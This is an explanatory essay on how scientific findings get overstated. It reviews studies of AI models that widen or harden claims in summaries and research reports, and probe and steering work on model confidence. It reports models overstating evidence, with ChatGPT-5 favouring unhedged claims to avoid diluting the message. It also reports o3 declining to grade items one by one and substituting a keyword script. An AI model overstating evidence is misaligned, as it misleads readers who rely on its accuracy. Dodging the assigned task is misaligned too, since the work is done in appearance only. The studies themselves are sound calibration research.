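The strength of the evidence for a scientific finding depends on who took part in the study, how well the researchers designed it, and whether others got the same result. Readers learn most of this from the wording of a sentence, so leaving out a few words can make a finding seem much broader or firmer than it is.

### Two ways to overstate a finding

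Suppose researchers randomly assign 340 adults with mild insomnia to take evening walks or carry on as before. After eight weeks, the walkers fall asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than the others. Nobody has repeated the trial, and many participants dropped out, so the researchers call the evidence weak.

| Sentence in a summary | Population | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence from one trial suggests that evening walks help adults with mild insomnia fall asleep sooner. | Kept | Kept |
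| Weak evidence from one trial suggests that evening walks help people fall asleep sooner. | Widened | Kept |
| Evening walks help adults with mild insomnia fall asleep sooner. | Kept | Dropped |
| Evening walks improve sleep. | Widened | Dropped |

Widening the population a finding covers changes the reference class. Someone who already falls asleep within ten minutes can't fall asleep 12 minutes sooner, so the trial's average doesn't apply to them. If the degree of support is left out, readers don't know that one more trial could overturn the result.

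The last sentence is a *generic statement*, a claim about a kind of thing, with no stated quantity or limits. Generic statements don't imply any particular frequency. For example, "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only adult females do.

### How experts grade support

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, grades its confidence in many of its statements as very low, low, medium, high or very high. It bases each grade on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Statements with very low confidence rarely reach the final reports.

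GRADE, a system widely used in medicine to rate evidence, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts as low. Reviewers lower the rating if, for example, the studies are seriously flawed, inconsistent with one another or too small. They also lower it if the participants differ from the people the question is about. Evidence rated moderate for adults with mild insomnia may therefore be rated only low for people in general, so a sentence that widens the population can overstate the support as well as the scope.

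These grades are closer to Keynes's weight than to a probability, because experts can have high confidence that something is unlikely, or high certainty that a treatment doesn't work.

High-certainty evidence is rare in medicine. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, cites a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and assesses medical studies. Of 1,567 interventions, about 10% had high-certainty evidence on their main outcome, 30% had moderate, 34% low and 24% very low. IAI TV's *John Ioannidis*, an interview with the Stanford professor of medicine, gives 5.6% for 1,567 interventions, but it counts only those with high-quality evidence of a *benefit*. Both figures can be right, because some high-certainty evidence shows that a treatment doesn't help.

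The Cochrane figures can serve as a base rate. Someone who knows only that a treatment belongs to this class should expect that the evidence for it is probably of low or very low quality.

### Can models guess the experts' grade?

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models can identify how well supported a claim is. They used ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from recent IPCC reports that each end with a confidence label in brackets. They removed the labels from 300 sentences and asked models to rate the confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. To measure bias, they numbered the labels from 0 to 3 and calculated how far the models' answers were above or below the IPCC's label on average.

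| Respondent | Correct grade | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
| Small model trained on the other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Keyword rule written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% | +0.17 |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% | not given |
| Random guessing | 25% | not given |

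Without search, the best model chose the right grade about half the time, which is clearly better than chance, but some of this success may come from the wording of the sentences. When o3 received all 300 sentences at once, it refused to grade them individually and eventually wrote a short program to grade them. The program chose "high" for sentences with phrases such as "very likely", "medium" for words such as "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely". It contained no information about climate science, yet it did better than the three people and about as well as some of the language models.

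Lacombe and colleagues report that models overestimated confidence mainly for statements with low or medium grades. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it sounds, because "low" was the bottom grade in the test. Every mistake about a low-confidence statement therefore had to be an overestimate, and every mistake about a very-high-confidence statement had to be an underestimate. Any imperfect judge would show some of this pattern, for the same reason that the hard-easy effect appears in well-calibrated models. The average bias, which is more informative, was positive for nearly every model, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was less than a tenth of a grade.

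The researchers had to oversample "low" and "very high" statements in the small model's training data to match the test, so the test also seems to have contained a larger share of them than the reports do. A model that relied on how often the IPCC uses each grade would have been at a disadvantage.

Longer reasoning had a mixed effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% of the grades right with no reasoning and 45.0% with a reasoning budget of up to 192 tokens. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, then slowly rose to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Its overestimate of the average grade rose from 6% without reasoning to 21% at 384 tokens.

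The abstract concludes that more reasoning "consistently impairs rather than improves calibration". That claim is broader than its evidence, which comes from one fairly small model whose accuracy ended where it started. Still, the result fits the earlier base-rate results, in which more reasoning didn't make up for missing knowledge.

The second test used ratings from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which sorts substances and exposures into five groups by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 is for known causes, Group 2A for probable causes, Group 2B for possible causes, Group 3 for those the agency can't classify, and Group 4 for those that probably don't cause cancer. Lacombe and colleagues collected 1,053 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right group for 66.9% of them without reasoning and about 62% with it. Its overestimate rose from 16%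 to 36% with a modest amount of reasoning.

These figures are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how well a model would do by always choosing the most common group. The five groups also don't form a single scale of confidence, since Group 3 means the evidence is inadequate, while Group 4 means it points the other way.

### Did search find the evidence or the label?

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models can grade complex claims almost perfectly once they have the relevant evidence, and that their main problem is access to it.

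A simpler explanation is that the models found the answers online. The IPCC reports are public and contain each test sentence word for word, followed by its grade, so a search for the sentence could easily return a label such as "(medium confidence)" with it. The researchers didn't block IPCC pages or check how often the search results contained the label. The size of the improvement also suggests copying, because grading a claim from the underlying studies requires judgement, and the researchers doubt that even climate scientists would do well on the test.

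A model should look up an expert grade if one exists, but it can't do this for claims that no expert body has graded, such as most new findings. To test whether a model can grade evidence itself, researchers could block its access to the IPCC reports and every page that quotes them, or use statements from a report that the IPCC has not yet published.

### Summaries that widen the finding

A model can also overstate a finding when it has been given the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

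They counted a text as *generalised* if it reported at least one result as a generic statement, in the present tense, or as a recommendation. For example, one trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the comparison and the 26 weeks, and it called the drug safe although the trial conclusion described above doesn't mention safety.

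The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The share was 20% for the original abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
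| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Almost all the models generalised more often than the abstracts, and several newer ones were worse than their predecessors. Peters and Chin-Yee single out Claude as an exception because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This distinction is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalised in 40% of cases (p = 0.064), compared with 41% for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047). Only ChatGPT-4.5's result is counted as significant, but neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis.

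Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, though they stress that the idea is untested. The prompt might also have led to longer summaries, which are more likely to count as generalised because a single broad claim is enough. The analysis didn't adjust for length. Asking the models to work step by step had no significant effect overall.

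For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries written by human experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles, but those by the three models in this comparison (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) did. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the model summaries as nearly five times as likely as the human ones to contain broad generalisations.

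That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread. If 40% of the human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, about 76% of the models' summaries would, which is less than twice as many. The paper also describes Llama 3.3 as 39 times more likely to generalise than the abstracts, although the shares in the table are 89% and 20%. The difference is still large, but the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists. Press officers, who have reasons to make a finding sound exciting, might have generalised more often.

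The three criteria also count small and large changes alike. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" for the same group. This counts as a generalisation, as the dulaglutide summary does, but is far less likely to mislead a patient. The percentages therefore show how often models broaden a finding at all, but not how often the change is serious.

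### Research reports by newer models

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest follow-up on models of 2026, but it measures something slightly different. It studies systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. It calls a claim *smoothed* if some evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole warrants only something weaker or narrower.

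For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for exceptions, limits and contrary results. A language model then compared the conclusion with what both agents found and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated. The table gives results for one of the four sets of research questions.

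| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Some of the smoothed claims widened the scope of a finding. Certain image-recognition models need less computing power in particular comparisons, but one report presented this as an advantage of the whole family. Other claims dropped the degree of support, such as one that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces. Others combined results that nobody had tested together, such as those for three ways of making a model faster, which may not work well together.

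The scores are less certain than the table suggests. Two people scored 73 of the claims by the same rules and gave the same score 58% of the time, though they rarely differed by more than one point. One of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially overstated. The study also has no human-written reports for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a human reviewer would do better.

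Even so, noise can't easily explain the large differences between systems. The 2025 ranking also seems to be a poor guide to current models. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science, but in this test both GPT systems overstated claims less often than both Claude systems. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that the ranking has reversed.

One cause seems to be that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were extracts of a few hundred characters. Limits and exceptions often appear deep in a paper, so such short extracts miss them. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write the reports again with the full text of the cited documents, instructions on matching claims to evidence, or both.

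| Condition | Luna: scored 3 or more | Sonnet 5: scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Both changes together removed more than half of the overstated claims, while each alone did much less. The main conclusions often stayed the same but gained the missing conditions. So instructions can help, although the request for accuracy backfired in 2025. The difference may be that the newer instructions were specifically about calibration, while the older prompt only warned against inaccuracies in general. But the models and tasks also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes.

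### How people and models read generic statements

Whether a generic statement misleads depends on what readers take it to mean. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate, on five-point scales, how broadly 18 findings from psychology and medicine applied and how credible they were. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding appeared as a generic statement ("statins reduce the risk of..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

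The table shows how far each group's ratings of generic statements were above or below those of laypeople.

| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in the two fields read the statements more narrowly than laypeople did, and the models read them more broadly. So a researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" may mean a narrower claim than a patient or a chatbot will infer.

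People saw a finding as less general when it was written in the past tense. This effect was much stronger for psychologists than for laypeople, and weaker still, if present at all, for the two models. The 2025 study counted a change to the present tense as overgeneralisation and suggested that developers make their models summarise in the past tense. That may not help lay readers much, because "walking helped people sleep" may sound almost as broad to them as "walking helps people sleep". Saying who took part in the trial is probably a better safeguard.

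Higher ratings aren't necessarily mistakes, because Peters and colleagues had no correct answer for how general or credible each finding was. The experiment shows only that the models differ from people. The participants saw each finding without any details of the study, and some of the findings, including the one about statins, are supported by a great deal of other research, which DeepSeek often cited in its explanations.

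The last question was how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time. In one answer, the reason given was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. Yet an earlier DeepSeek model had generalised in 46 to 87% of its summaries of medical abstracts, so a model's answer to such a question may be a poor guide to how it writes.

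### When a generic statement is appropriate

Generic statements are often the best way to report established knowledge. Decades of consistent evidence support the statement "Smoking causes lung cancer", and adding "in the people studied" would wrongly suggest doubt about everyone else. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are appropriate when the evidence supports them, and that generic ones can make science easier to understand. Some participants in the 2026 study pointed out that "was effective" could suggest that a treatment no longer works. But Peters and colleagues warn that even when a result is robust, a generic statement can mislead by hiding how much the effect varies between people and circumstances.

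What counts as faithful depends on the request. If someone asks for a summary of one paper, the summary should claim no more than the paper does. If they ask whether evening walks help with insomnia, they want an answer based on all the evidence, not a list of each trial's results. A short present-tense answer is fine if it gives the right population and the strength of the evidence, as in "Walking may help adults with mild insomnia, but the evidence is weak." This is only nine words longer than "Walking improves sleep", which gives neither.

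Models can also make a claim too narrow. In the 2025 study, most models did this much less often than they made a claim too broad, though Claude 2 did it slightly more often.

### Everyday health questions

McNeil argues that chatbots overstate the evidence most on everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, because people write a lot about them but the research is thin. McNeil founded Metafact, a service that reviews health claims, and so has an interest in showing that chatbots review such claims badly. The argument relies on other people's research, mainly the Cochrane figures and an audit of chatbots in *BMJ Open*.

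HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes the audit. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. McNeil reports that about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on the other three topics, and that the chatbots declined to answer only twice.

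The difference between topics fits McNeil's argument, but the audit doesn't test it directly. Every question had a clear, evidence-based answer, so the audit didn't examine what chatbots do when nobody knows the answer. The researchers also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) notes that the error rates are therefore probably higher than neutral questions would produce, and that newer or paid versions may do better. McNeil doubts that newer models would change the main result, but this is only an opinion.

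McNeil also goes too far in arguing that language doesn't match the strength of the evidence for "the other 90%" of health knowledge. By the Cochrane figures, another 30% of interventions have evidence of moderate certainty. Models are also somewhat sensitive to the quality of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than chance on the IPCC's grades, and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when a text cited a better source or a controlled experiment.

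eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that some of the bad answers hedged too much, giving "false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims. Presenting the safety of a well-tested vaccine as an open question misstates the evidence as much as presenting a single small trial as proof. The 49.6% includes both kinds of error, so it isn't a rate of overconfidence.

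## Does a model register more about its evidence than it says?

A model that states a weak finding too firmly might still carry information about how weak it is. For every token, each of the model's layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations* or the *hidden state*, which anyone with a copy of an open model can record. If these numbers differ between well-supported and weak claims, developers could use them to warn readers when the model's wording is too confident.

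### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from the hidden state. To build one for evidence grades, a researcher would:

1. Collect claims with known grades and run each one through the model, leaving the model itself unchanged.
2. Record the hidden state *h* at one layer, usually at the claim's last token.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which the formula below gives high probabilities to well-supported claims and low ones to the rest.
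4. Test the formula on claims that played no part in step 3.

$$P(\text{well supported}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *w* · *h* means multiplying each number in the hidden state by its weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it.

A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can read information from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. At the second token after an answer, a probe could read both whether the answer was right and how much confidence the model would state, but changing the activations there did not affect the stated confidence.

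Researchers have to intervene on a model's hidden state to find out what information it uses. They can add a direction to the state (*steering*), replace part of it with an average (*ablation*), or copy in the state from another run (*patching*). If the output changes as predicted, the information helps to produce it.

### Reading the evidence grade

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) applied probes to medical evidence. The study compiled 45,134 claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low. It covered 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including some adapted to medicine and some trained to reason. Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to state the grade.

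The main measure was the AUROC, calculated for each of the four grades. For "very low", it is the probability that a random very-low claim gets a higher "very low" score than a random claim with another grade, so 50% is chance. Each model's four results were averaged, and the median average across the models was 71.8%. When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the grades before training the probes, this median dropped to 44.8%, so the probes had picked up a real pattern.

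Without examples, six models stated no usable grade, and the other 16 stated the right one 22% of the time, which is about chance (25%). Showing the models eight graded examples didn't improve their accuracy. The probes were right 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about evidence but don't express it.

These accuracy figures make the probes look better than they are. Almost half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had a low grade, so a program that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe. The AUROC is better evidence because a constant answer scores only 50% on it. The rank correlation with the true grades is also better evidence, and it was 0.34 for the probes and −0.03 for the stated grades.

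The comparison was also uneven. The probes were trained on 14,425 graded claims, while the models were shown at most eight, and the grading convention was very hard to guess. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of single trials. These claims were graded moderate, low or very low according to whether the trial's automated quality score ranked in the top, middle or bottom band of the database. A sentence reporting that a drug reduced pain doesn't reveal where its trial ranked, so the models may have failed partly because nobody could determine the grade from the claim alone.

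### What the probes had picked up

A probe can succeed by reading something that merely tends to accompany the evidence grade. Tayebi Arasteh tested several such explanations.

| Test | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 71.8% |
| Word statistics, with no language model | 78.9% |
| Probe within a single source of claims | 59.9% |
| Probe on topics absent from its training | 58.0% |
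| Probe on a grading framework absent from its training | 52.0% |

The second row is the most damaging. This classifier counts words and short sequences in each claim, and gives more weight to those that few other claims contain. It predicted the grades better than the probe did for any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden state to it lowered the AUROC by 5.6 points. The drop is probably due to overfitting, since an ideal classifier would ignore useless information, so it doesn't prove that the hidden state has nothing to add. But word statistics also beat the probe at picking the better-supported of two claims with different grades, by 8 to 9 points, whether or not the claims had similar wording.

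The signal was mostly vocabulary, but it included more than length, hedging and rare words, since the probe scored 11 points higher than a classifier that used only those features.

Probes trained on two of the three grading frameworks also performed at chance on the third. Two of the frameworks were the grades of American expert panels, one on preventive care and one on community health programmes, and the other was a ranking of trials. Some loss was inevitable, because the rank of a single trial differs from an expert panel's view of all the evidence. But if the probes had found a general representation of how well a claim is supported, they should have worked at least partly on the third framework.

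Results for new topics ranged from 39% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. They were high where a topic's claims came from one source with its own pattern of grades, because recognising the source was enough to score well.

The signal does not seem to track whether a claim is true. Of the 513 high-grade claims, 396 described once-standard treatments that a trial had later overturned, so a high grade often went with a false claim. In a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the direction for grade predicted truth at 50.4%, which is about chance. However, only the low and high grades had enough claims for this test, and the two groups came largely from different sources. A probe could tell the groups apart almost perfectly (99.9%), probably by their style, so these results don't show that the signal measures evidence.

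The models also did not seem to use the signal. Steering six of them along the grade direction changed the certainty they expressed no more than steering them in a random direction did. The signal was strongest in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and weakest in the reasoning models. We would expect the opposite if it reflected medical knowledge.

A probe could still flag claims with low or very low grades, with an AUROC of 69.2%, but ordinary text software would do about as well without access to a model's internals.

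### Accuracy and stated confidence

A model's hidden state may contain more information about its own answers than the model states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt asked a model only to solve a problem, a probe of its hidden state predicted how often it would succeed in 50 attempts. When the prompt asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, a probe predicted the confidence it would state.

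In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The accuracy and confidence directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to be calibrated but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

A right angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. The axes on a chart of people's height and weight are perpendicular, but tall people tend to be heavier. In general, two probes with weights *a* and *b* give readings with a correlation of

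$$\frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma\, a)(b^\top \Sigma\, b)}}$$

where Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. This can be large even when *a* and *b* are at right angles.

Miao and Ungar checked for such a connection. They extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, and found that the directions for one explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power. So accuracy and stated confidence seem largely separate in this model.

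However, the accuracy probe can predict only which problems the model tends to solve. It reads the hidden state before the model answers, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem.

When a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the activation directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the effect, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

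Steering along the confidence direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Miao and Ungar then steered each stated figure towards the accuracy probe's estimate, which reduced the calibration error from between 15 and 36 points to between 3 and 11. Most of this improvement came from the probe, which was trained on problems with known results. A developer could get much the same benefit by displaying the probe's estimate directly.

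### How a model arrives at the number it states

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and Conmy's team tested these possibilities with trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

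Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the confidence that Gemma later stated. This worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the position where the rating was due worked best in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into the run for a high-confidence one, which lowered the stated confidence even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between answers with similar confidence did not consistently raise or lower it, so the copied activations evidently carried information about confidence and not just the content of the other answer.

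When Kumaran and colleagues blocked the path from the line break to the position where the model was about to give its rating, 21% of the ratings changed. Blocking an irrelevant token, as a control, changed about 10%. Blocking access to the question and answer themselves had no more effect than the control. They conclude that the model produces its stated rating mainly by retrieval, though probably not only that way. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

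The stored signal contains more than token probability. Several measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This matters for catching mistakes because, as *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out, a model that always picks the most probable token would have no basis for doubting its choice if its confidence were simply that probability. But Gemma's stated confidence was no better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

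In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They worked mainly with two 3-billion-parameter models, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones and selected cases where the model's confidence fell. They compared the runs with the wrong and correct answers and traced the difference in confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. In both models, removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases.

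This is good evidence that the components produce high ratings, but weaker evidence that they are a mechanism specific to overconfidence. A model will often rate its own answer as more plausible than one it wouldn't have given, even when the other answer is correct. The same components might therefore produce confidence in correct answers too.

Zhao and colleagues also report that ablating ten components reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error on one test from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160. The ablation may therefore have made the model state nearly the same confidence for every question. A milder form of steering had a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146.

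### Which comparison settles the dispute?

Whether a model "knows more than it says" depends on how hard the researcher tried to elicit the information in words. For example, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied small models in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took 50 questions with right and wrong answers and calculated the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of answer. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along this direction. On a test of school science, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%.

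The 44.4% came from a weak method that scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its wording. A correct answer in unusual words gets a low score, and the prompt never shows the options together. A stronger method lists the options with letters in the prompt and compares the model's probabilities for each letter.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly compared their direction with the weaker method, so their results don't show that the hidden state beats the best answer a model can give. Their largest gains, of 38 to 52 percentage points, were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. True answers to these questions often deny a common claim, so their wording may reveal that they are true. A direction learned from science questions didn't transfer to TruthfulQA, so it wasn't a general sign of correctness.

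To test whether hidden states add anything to what the output already reveals, researchers can train two error predictors on the same labelled examples. One uses the question's text and the model's best output, and the other uses the same information plus the hidden state. If the second predicts errors better on new questions, the hidden state contains something useful that the output lacks. Even a fair comparison of hidden states against output wouldn't show this.

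Two recent studies come close to this design, and they found small gains at most. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether certain identifiers exist, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, but there was little room for improvement because other information already predicted the errors almost perfectly. All four gains were statistically reliable.

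In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the hidden state predicted correct answers 2.4 percentage points better than the best features of the prompt, such as the question's category, but 2.5 points worse among obscure questions. Both differences are within the noise. The paper explains that correctness may be hard to find inside a model because it is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". A refusal, by contrast, is the model's own decision, so the activations that produce it must encode it in some form.

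So the models tested in this way seem to register little about correctness that the question or their output doesn't already reveal, although hidden states can help a little with multiple-choice questions. The evidence-grade probes do worse by the same standard, because the text alone was a better predictor. These results don't affect the experiments on how Gemma produces its confidence rating, because those experiments test what causes the rating, and a signal can cause a rating without being more accurate than the rating itself.

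### Do models act on their confidence?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a confidence signal influences a model's decision to answer or only the confidence number it states. Four models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

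GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and more often when its confidence in the first round had been low. This confidence came from token probabilities, calibrated on other questions. It predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Stated confidence, measured separately, also helped to predict abstention in all four models, although it was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

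The models used their confidence, but not very efficiently. GPT-4o had answered 64% of the questions correctly in the first round. When it declined more than half of them, its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to 30%.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward lower or higher confidence. The model abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% when they pushed its confidence down as far as they tried, and 7.0% when they pushed it up. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59% to 54%.

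The researchers derived the steering direction by comparing cases in which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases in which the preference was weak. Steering may therefore have acted partly on the choice itself and not only on an earlier estimate of confidence. The first-round results avoid this problem because the researchers measured confidence when the models had no option to abstain. Together, the two results make a good case that confidence affects the decision.

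Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that Gemma's hidden state held extra information about whether its answer was right. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 from the model's token probabilities. A model can therefore act consistently on its confidence even when that confidence only weakly predicts whether it is right.

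### Is this literally confidence?

People who say that a person is 75% sure usually mean that the person has a certain state of mind, which philosophers call a *credence*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether the same can be literally true of a language model. They defend three claims:

- Researchers who ascribe credences to models generally mean it literally.
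- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models do have them, the usual methods may not measure them.

To support the first claim, they point out that researchers want models to be honest about their confidence, not just to imitate a well-calibrated person. This distinction makes sense only if models have some confidence to report honestly.

The second claim depends on what a credence is. Behaviourists treat credences as a way of summarising an agent's choices. If the choices are consistent enough, we can describe them as if the agent were weighing probabilities. Mentalists hold that credences are real internal states that, together with what the agent wants, cause its behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean credences in the mentalist sense, since the researchers hope to learn how the model works.

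On this view, if a probe can tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, the model must contain information related to truth, but that information needn't be a belief. Keeling and Street note that the probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth.

Keeling and Street's third claim concerns the three standard measures. A single stated figure depends partly on chance, because the software picks tokens at random. Repeated answers reduce this problem, but how often they agree depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the odds in favour of "yes" are 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they become 3^(1/*T*) to 1 at temperature *T*. The probability of "yes" is then 75% at a temperature of 1, 90% at 0.5 and 63% at 2, although nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using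 the temperature from training, usually 1, but say we still lack a reason to think the resulting frequencies reflect credences.

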